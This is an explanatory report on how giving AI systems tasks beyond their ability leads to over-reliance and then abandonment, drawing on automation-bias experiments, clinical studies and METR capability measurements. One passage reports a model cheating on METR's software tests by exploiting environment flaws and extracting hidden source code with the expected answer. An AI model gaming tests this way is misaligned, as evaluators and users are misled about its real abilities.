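# Over-reliance on AI given tasks beyond its ability, and the loss of trust that follows

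## The claim and the terms it uses

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or using the system for work that a person would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, or doing without a system that would have done better. Psychologists and engineers studied both long before current AI, among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who worked with automatic controls, and they usually treat them as opposite errors. The claim in this report is that the first leads to the second: people who give an AI system work beyond its ability come to over-rely on it, and when it fails they lose so much trust in it that they stop using it even for work it does well.

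Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The manufacturer tested it on adults, and on adults it gives the right answer 95 times in 100. The hospital runs it on every patient, children included, and on children it is right only 70 times in 100. The hospital's own radiologists are right 88 times in 100 for both groups. Nobody knows the software's figure for children, because nobody has measured it, and for some months the doctors accept whatever it reports. Then a child goes home with a pneumonia that the software missed and that no doctor looked for. Two similar cases come to light. The doctors had expected better. They begin to assume that any reading may be wrong, they stop opening the reports for adults as well as children, and at the end of the year the hospital cancels the licence. (Hospital and figures are imaginary.)

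The claim has five links:

1. Overextension: people give a system more opportunity, meaning tasks, authority and access, than its ability justifies.
2. Over-reliance: they accept its output in cases where it is wrong.
3. Disappointment: they notice that it performs worse than they expected.
4. Distrust: they come to expect that it will fail or do harm.
5. Abandonment: they judge it untrustworthy in general and drop it, even for work it does well.

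Suppose the imaginary hospital X-rays 800 adults and 200 children a month, and either the software or a radiologist decides each case alone. If the software decides every case, 900 patients get the right answer (760 adults and 140 children). If radiologists decide every case, 880 do. If the software handles the adults and radiologists handle the children, 936 do. So the hospital does worse after abandoning the software than it did while misapplying it to children. But if children made up more than 28 per cent of patients, using the software on everyone would be worse than not having it.

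No single work seems to contain the whole sequence. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, comes closest. It describes how users start to accept incorrect output, and how the resulting errors can make people lose trust in AI systems. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives a shorter version, in which people at first assume that automation is perfect and any mistake quickly erodes their trust. In a study of an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, one pilot predicted that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

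### Ability and opportunity

In this report, an ability is a rate of success on a stated kind of task, such as reading chest X-rays of adults correctly 95 times in 100. "Good at X-rays" is too vague to describe an ability, and a buyer who thinks in those terms will not notice that reading children's X-rays is a different task.

Opportunity covers the tasks people give the system, the authority they attach to its output, and whatever it can access, such as patient records. Opportunity exceeds ability when nobody knows the system's success rate on a task, or when that rate is too low for the authority its output carries. Software that is right 70 times in 100 may be accurate enough if it only sorts the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist, but it is not accurate enough to send patients home.

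The hospital bought the system as decision support, meaning software that advises a person who makes the final decision. Once the doctors stopped looking at the scans themselves, their use of it became delegation, in which the system carries out the task and the person stays responsible for the result. Researchers use the term "human-AI team" for people and AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal.

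The pairing of ability with opportunity predates this software. Management researchers explain how well employees perform by their ability, motivation and opportunity. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) brings two related schemes into the design of human-machine teams. In the first, Falcone and Castelfranchi's model of trust, an agent needs competence, willingness and favourable outside conditions to succeed at a task. The second is COM-B, a model of behaviour change by Michie, van Stralen and West (2011), whose parts are capability, opportunity and motivation. Both schemes treat opportunity as something an agent needs and may lack. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also want people to limit an autonomous machine's opportunity, for ethical reasons and for safety, by setting explicit bounds on what it may do. The reason for limits in the five-link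 claim is simpler, that the machine may not be good enough at the task.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation in general into four categories that later researchers still use. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse means that designers automate a function, and managers install the automation, without due regard for how it will affect human performance. Operators then tend to be left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do.

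In these terms, the hospital's managers abused the software by running it on children, the doctors misused it, and disuse followed. The managers made the original mistake but did not depend on the software themselves.

Parasuraman and Riley write that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. In the five-link claim, abuse leads to disuse through misuse. That needs its own evidence, because abuse can also lead to disuse directly. Disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because designers ignored how rare the condition is. Suppose the software catches 95 of every 100 pneumonias, wrongly flags 5 of every 100 healthy patients, and one patient in 100 has pneumonia. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 who are ill and 495 who are healthy, so about five in six alarms are false. Doctors could stop using such a system within a week without ever having relied on it.

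Real cases of misuse and disuse tend to occur separately. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that shaped much of the later research, Lee and See (2004) describe an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Lee and See present these as opposite failures by different people with different machines, not as stages in one history.

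### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or accepting its output. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

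Circumstances often keep people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. A night-shift doctor might distrust her hospital's X-ray software but accept its readings because forty scans are waiting and she must justify every override in writing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) lists obedience to authority among the reasons. It also covers an experiment in which assertive phrasing raised reliance on AI without raising trust, although other researchers found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it.

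This matters for the five-link claim because organisations can count clicks far more easily than measure attitudes. The night doctor's record of clicks would still look like trust long after she had stopped trusting the AI, and a fall in use might only reflect a change in policy.

Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Raees and Papangelis count each acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and each rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* gives a broader clinical definition that includes seeking or following AI input that adds no value. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) distinguishes between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and using the AI but verifying its answer. It defines over-reliance as a population's drift from verifying to accepting. The choice of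 definition matters in practice. If an AI misreads 5 of every 100 adult scans, a doctor who accepts every reading unchecked over-relies in 5 of every 100 adult cases under the narrow definition. If she starts receiving scans of children, and the AI misreads 30 of every 100, she over-relies in 30 of every 100 of those cases, although her habit has not changed.

### Calibration

Lee and See use a graph with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in the system on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, which they call calibrated trust. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and the area below it is what they call distrust, which may lead to disuse.

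Resolution and specificity matter just as much. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if her confidence in the software falls by only two points when its success rate falls from 95 to 70 percent. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, moment or situation. The hospital's software is right 90 percent of the time across all its patients, so a doctor who expects 90 percent accuracy for every patient seems perfectly calibrated, but she trusts it too much for children and too little for adults. Abandonment is a failure of specificity because people distrust the whole system when only part of its work deserves distrust.

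Good calibration does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting findings on whether it improves them, and Chiou and Lee's explanation that calibration does not matter when the person's and the machine's performance are highly correlated. If radiologists and their software misread the same scans, the radiologists gain very little from knowing when to doubt the software.

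Lee and See's "distrust" is also broader than the word in the five-link claim. A doctor who thinks the software is right 85 times in 100 on adults, when the true figure is 95, falls below their diagonal, so they would call her attitude distrust even though she does not expect the software to fail. Many later researchers treat distrust as an expectation of failure or harm, separate from trust and with its own causes. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) builds on several studies that found trust and distrust to be related but distinct dimensions. On that view, a person can trust and distrust the same system at once, in different respects. A doctor might trust the software to spot a large pneumonia but distrust it on anything faint. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* also discusses this possibility.

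### Trustworthiness

A person's trust in a system may not match the system's trustworthiness, because people can misjudge it. The standard analysis of trustworthiness, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), comes from research on trust between people in organisations and divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain. In their example, colleagues trust a technical specialist with analysis but would not send the specialist to make contact with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

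Software has no goodwill, so Lee and See translate the three bases of trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it within its designer's intent). The hospital's software stopped deserving trust on the basis of purpose with the first child's X-ray, well before anyone saw an error. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis can be fragile. Doctors who know only that the software has been right so far have no other reason to trust it when it is wrong.

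If ability is specific to a domain, the software's failure on children is little evidence of how well it works on adults. For the doctors to stop trusting it altogether, they must either generalise from one kind of patient to another or change their view of something other than its ability. They might conclude, for instance, that the manufacturer had misled them, which would be closer to betrayal than to disappointment.

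### What evidence each link needs

Showing overextension requires records of what people used the system for and how often it succeeds at that work. A failure alone isn't enough, because the hospital's software fails on 5 in every 100 adults even on the task its maker tested it for.

To establish over-reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites Gaube and colleagues (2021), who found that some physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. The 2026 paper also cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was the more common error, so researchers can't assume that people start out trusting AI too much. The claim also requires that over-reliance result from giving AI tasks beyond its ability. Time pressure could also cause it, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible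 AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system.

To show that a failure disappointed people, a study must have measured their expectations beforehand, and somebody must have noticed the failure. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* reports that trust tends to decline when an agent's capabilities are unclear and it falls short of expectations. But many errors go unnoticed, and over-reliance can then reinforce itself instead of leading to a loss of trust. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes decision-makers who use AI tools for forecasts that are hard to check. Because nothing corrects them, they trust the tools more, use them more, and make more bad decisions.

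Distrust here means a loss of trust that goes beyond a sensible correction. A doctor who lowers her expectation for children from 95 to 70 has become better calibrated. According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, trust can drop sharply after a person sees an AI make an error, but conspicuous errors can sometimes help people learn and become better calibrated over time. Distinguishing distrust from better calibration requires measuring trust and distrust repeatedly, and separately from use.

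Abandonment requires the strictest test. Researchers would have to show that, on tasks where the system still outperforms them, people who saw it fail elsewhere reject it more often than comparable people who saw no failure. Without that comparison, researchers could not rule out that people under-rely on the system because they overestimate their own skill or were already uncomfortable with machines.

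Evidence for each step separately would not show how often overextension leads to abandonment. There are four steps from one to the other, and if, for example, each follows from the steps before it 70% of the time, about one in four overextended systems would be abandoned. To measure the actual rate, researchers would have to follow the same people and the same system from the purchase onwards.

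## Why AI systems are given tasks they cannot do

The doctors in the imaginary hospital would not have let the software send children home if they had known it was right only 70 times in 100. They had no figure, so they guessed. People often have to guess when they decide which tasks to give an AI system. They go by how hard the task seems to them, how well the system did at something else, how good its output looks, or what a vendor or manager has promised. Most of these are decent guides to what a human colleague can do but work much less well for AI.

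### Uneven ability

People expect someone who is good at one task to be good at related ones. A consultant who can plan a product launch can usually also work out a brand strategy from a spreadsheet and some interviews. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026) tested whether the same holds for consultants who use AI. The journal version is from 2026, but the experiment dates from 2023 and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

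The 758 participants worked at Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. About half (385) invented and marketed a new shoe, in 18 tasks that ranged from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. The other 373 worked on a brand strategy case, in which they had to reconcile spreadsheet data with hints in interview notes. Professionals at the firm designed both assignments to be realistic and about equally complex. The researchers pretested them several times to make sure that the shoe tasks were within GPT-4's ability and that the brand case was beyond it.

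On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the work and worked 25.1 per cent faster than consultants without AI. Graders also rated their work higher. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 5.68 with GPT-4, 5.86 with GPT-4 and training materials, and 4.38 without AI. On the brand case, 84 per cent of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the training. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the surface numbers correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion.

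The difference between 71 and 60 per cent could be chance, since each group had only about 120 people, but the trained group clearly did no better. The training taught consultants how to get good output from GPT-4, which is little help on a task they shouldn't be using it for.

The experiment is limited as evidence for the five-link claim because the researchers picked the brand case knowing GPT-4 couldn't solve it, and they decided who got GPT-4. They measured the damage from using GPT-4 on a task beyond its ability, but not how often consultants would have used it that way on their own.

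Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that they do worse with it. They call it jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side. Since the boundary depends on how well people work with AI, it can differ from person to person. They cite a 2024 study of small-business owners in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, in which AI advice helped the stronger performers, but the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it.

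GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand case, but newer models are still uneven in what they can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

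In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

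### Generalising from one success to another

Nobody can try a system on every task before using it, so people try a few and extrapolate. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this extrapolation the "human generalization function". It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered a different one.

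To measure it, they asked people online how likely a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered another question and asked for a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it, such as a chemistry question followed by one about metabolism. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their estimates. The predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This should help keep people's expectations in check, provided that they see the wrong answers.

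Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how a more capable model can do worse. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can also answer every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user might correctly conclude that the first model can only do arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all of mathematics.

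Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. The first model gives her 100 right answers, while the second gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the second model is worth more to her (150 right answers against 100). If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the second model leaves her worse off than having no model, by the equivalent of 700 right answers, while the first is still worth 100.

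Instead of recruiting new participants, the researchers then used BERT to predict people's expectations of eight real models, and compared these predictions with the models' answers. They varied how sure a person would have to be before using a model. At a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). At 99 per cent, where a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca the best (0.392).

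The gap at 99 per cent is tiny and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. The similarity of the scores matters more. When wrong answers count for so much, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. That is a little under 40 per cent for all eight models, so people would be a little over 60 per cent confident in wrong answers, whichever model they use. These are estimates after a single exchange with an unnamed model, and someone who has used a system for months has more evidence to judge it by.

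### Polished output

A consultant who has misunderstood a case will often write a muddled report, and the muddle warns the reader. AI removes much of that warning. In the brand case, answers from consultants without AI scored 5.86 for coherence, those from consultants with GPT-4 scored 6.90, and those from consultants with GPT-4 and training scored 7.33. The order is the exact reverse of the order for correctness. (The averages cover right and wrong answers together, so they don't prove that the wrong answers were the polished ones.)

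Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that the same thing happens with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. They worry more about agents fluent and confident enough for people to relax their judgement than about agents that are obviously bad. The article is an opinion piece, but it cites an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" than in work attributed to a chatbot.

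An AI system can pass a test even when it lacks the ability being tested. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Anyone who looked only at the result would have credited the model with an ability it had not shown.

### Buyers, managers and vendors

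The person who decides what a system will do often doesn't see its mistakes. A hospital manager, for example, can extend scan-reading software to children without ever reading a scan. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" covers this kind of decision, and MITRE's *The Cult of AI* describes the beliefs behind it. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, calls people who think AI applies more broadly than it does "pixie dusters". They commonly take a model that works well on one problem and reuse it on another without the right data, equipment or training.

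Urgency can also lead organisations to give AI systems tasks they cannot do. A 2012 Defense Science Board study, cited by MITRE, found that the US military had rushed most of its unmanned systems into use because of the pressing needs of conflict, with too little support and training. Saving labour is another motive, as when Amazon let an automated system dismiss warehouse workers. MITRE also complains that some vendors ask buyers for blind faith in data. These examples don't show how common such decisions are.

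Cost comparisons can mislead a manager too. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared what they spent with what people spend for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the AI models were at best cheaper up to a budget of about $3,300, and people were cheaper beyond that. A manager who saw the savings on small improvements and handed over the large ones as well would pay more.

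Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, also tempt buyers to give AI systems tasks they cannot do. The tasks in METR's tests are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well.

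### Ability at what success rate?

METR measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. It fits a curve that predicts how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way.

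For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The 80 per cent horizon was much shorter: 3 hours 6 minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, or 4 hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

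On the lower figure, a curve like METR's puts the success rate at about 76 per cent for a task that takes an expert four hours. That may be enough for a programmer who can run the result and discard it if it doesn't work. It is too low for a company that needs an 80 per cent success rate, and far too low for one that won't check the result. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 99 per cent of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the same curve suggests a few minutes, but that is a guess.

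The horizons are uncertain. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

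The November 2026 update raised the figures again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A buyer would still need to know how often the models succeed at such tasks.

Results from real work are far lower than benchmark-based estimates. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, and finds 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing experts who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. But Naam puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 times the OpenAI figure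 and 41 times the Google one, which is more than that difference can explain.

### Whether progress closes the gap

Overextension might resolve without intervention if systems improve fast enough. This argument is good for a task of fixed size. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). It could not complete an hour-long software task with 80 per cent reliability, but within a year such a task was well within Mythos Preview's range. If horizons double every four months, a system with an 80 per cent horizon of about three hours would reach four hours in about six weeks.

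Progress may even be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

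People may give models longer tasks as the models improve. On METR's curves, GPT-5 succeeds about three times in four on 34-minute tasks, and Mythos Preview does so on four-hour tasks. In both cases, the task is a quarter as long as the model's 50 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A team that switched from giving GPT-5 34-minute tasks to giving Mythos Preview four-hour tasks would see them fail just as often as before, and each failure would involve seven times as much work.

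It is hard to tell whether people enlarge tasks in this way, because good public data on the size of the tasks they delegate seem to be lacking, and the existing evidence is indirect. If AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, its researchers must be handing over much more than they used to. Ferrazzi and Smith cite a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool, but that is an attitude, which an executive can hold without delegating anything. In May 2026, however, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described companies as hesitant to hand over work despite Mythos Preview's record. Those companies delegate less than AI can handle, so they are more likely to rely on it too little than too much.

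Uneven progress is a stronger reason to doubt that the gap will close by itself. Models are improving fastest where a computer can check the answer, and people who see them succeed there may expect them to do as well at work that depends on judgement. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. As the models improved, staff may have begun to give them messier tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down. The models may also have improved less at real work than at tests.

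## How delegation turns into over-reliance

Giving a system work beyond its ability does little harm as long as somebody catches its mistakes. The hospital's software could misread the scans of 30 in every 100 children, and no child would go home untreated if a doctor examined each scan independently. Over-reliance begins when the doctor stops examining the scans, or still examines them but sees what the software has led her to expect.

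Researchers have several explanations for over-reliance. People may use the machine's output instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. They may relax after the machine has been right many times in a row, which is complacency. Or they may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. All three can happen to the same person during a single shift, but only complacency requires a high opinion of the machine.

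### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. A report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters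 told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The flights contained 100 events, and the aid gave no alert for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and the map were on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

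These students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it alerted them to about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. So people can over-rely on a system even when they underestimate its ability, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which over-reliance comes from excessive trust.

The students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 routine events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what those 12 events are, since in a real cockpit missing one engine fire would matter more than making many radio calls on time.

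A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and given the aid more weight. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that professional pilots made similar errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, and a pilot who remembers a confirming signal will not think he skipped a check.

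The same study provides some evidence that laziness is not the whole explanation. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a larger experiment using Joint Activity Testing, which examines people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, badly and in between. 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about the patient. The study compared four set-ups: no AI, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, AI notes on the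 patient's vital signs, and the prediction and notes together.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. In the misleading cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Some of these cases were routine, and participants without AI handled them easily. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference.

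Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't think participants made less effort or consciously left the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling nurses to try harder would achieve little. However, the figures describe the tool at its best and worst, and the harm on a real ward would depend on how often its predictions were that bad.

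Experience sometimes protects people from over-relying on AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group was so small that one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

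### Complacency after a run of successes

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has worked so far. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how a good first impression might produce it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

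When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Unlike in the aneurysm study, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

Ten correct answers in a row gave these radiologists good reason to trust the system, though the researchers had rigged the sample to produce that run. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right, while one that is right 70 per cent of the time, as this one was on the remaining 40 mammograms, has a 3 per cent chance. After the tenth correct answer, someone who began by considering every success rate equally likely should expect the system to be right about 92 per cent of the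 time.

The doctors in the imaginary hospital could end up in the same position without anyone rigging anything. Over months of adult scans, they would learn that the software is right 95 times in 100. Nothing on the screen would change when the first child's scan appeared, so they would expect the same accuracy for children. Overextension could cause over-reliance most directly when people get used to relying on a system for work it does well and someone then adds work it does badly.

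Every radiologist in the mammography experiment saw the initial run of correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that run. Measuring that would require a second group that saw errors from the start. The figures also compare ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, but not ratings made without any, so they don't show how many of the misjudged mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

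### When checking is not worth the effort

People may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more time and attention than they can spare, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this choice mathematically. In the basic version of their model, a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is and has no psychological bias may still delegate in a way that harms her employer.

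The worker picks two numbers between 0 and 1. One is *d*, the probability that she delegates the task to the AI. The other is *s*, the effort she puts into checking what the AI produces. If she catches an error, she does the task again herself. The probability that the task ends in success is

(1 − *d*)·*p*_w + *d*·*p*_a + *d*·(1 − *p*_a)·φ(*s*)·*p*_w

where *p*_w is the worker's own success rate, *p*_a is the AI's, and φ(*s*) is her chance of catching an AI error with effort *s*. The terms cover the ways to succeed: she does the task herself and gets it right, she delegates and the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and she catches the error and then succeeds herself.

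This example uses the default numbers from Huang and colleagues, which are illustrative and don't come from any workplace. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. She gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Her employer gains 14 and loses 12, and also bears 30 per cent of the burden of her effort. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 4 points of effort, running the AI takes none, and checking with full effort takes 1. Her chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α measures how good she is at checking.

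| What the worker does | Success rate | Worth to the worker | Worth to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks with full effort, but checks poorly (α = 0.2) | 72.5% | 2.75 | 6.4 |
| Delegates, checks well (α = 1) and chooses the effort that suits her best | 79% | 3.7 | 8.1 |

Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points (a tenth of the 14-point gap between success and failure) but saves 4 points of effort, so she delegates. Her employer loses 2.6 points and saves only 1.2.

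Whether the worker checks the AI's output depends on how good she is at checking. Catching an error is worth 6.5 points to her, because redoing the task recovers 14 points three times out of four and takes 4 points of effort. The AI errs 35 per cent of the time. For a poor checker with α = 0.2, the first bit of checking gains only 0.91 points for each point of effort, and further checking gains less, so she doesn't check at all. Her employer would prefer her to check as hard as she can, but she would lose 0.35 points by doing so.

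A good checker with α = 1 puts in a little over half of full effort, catches 53 per cent of the AI's errors, and succeeds more often than either she or the AI would alone. The same AI therefore makes one worker more valuable to her employer and another less valuable, even though they are equally good at the task.

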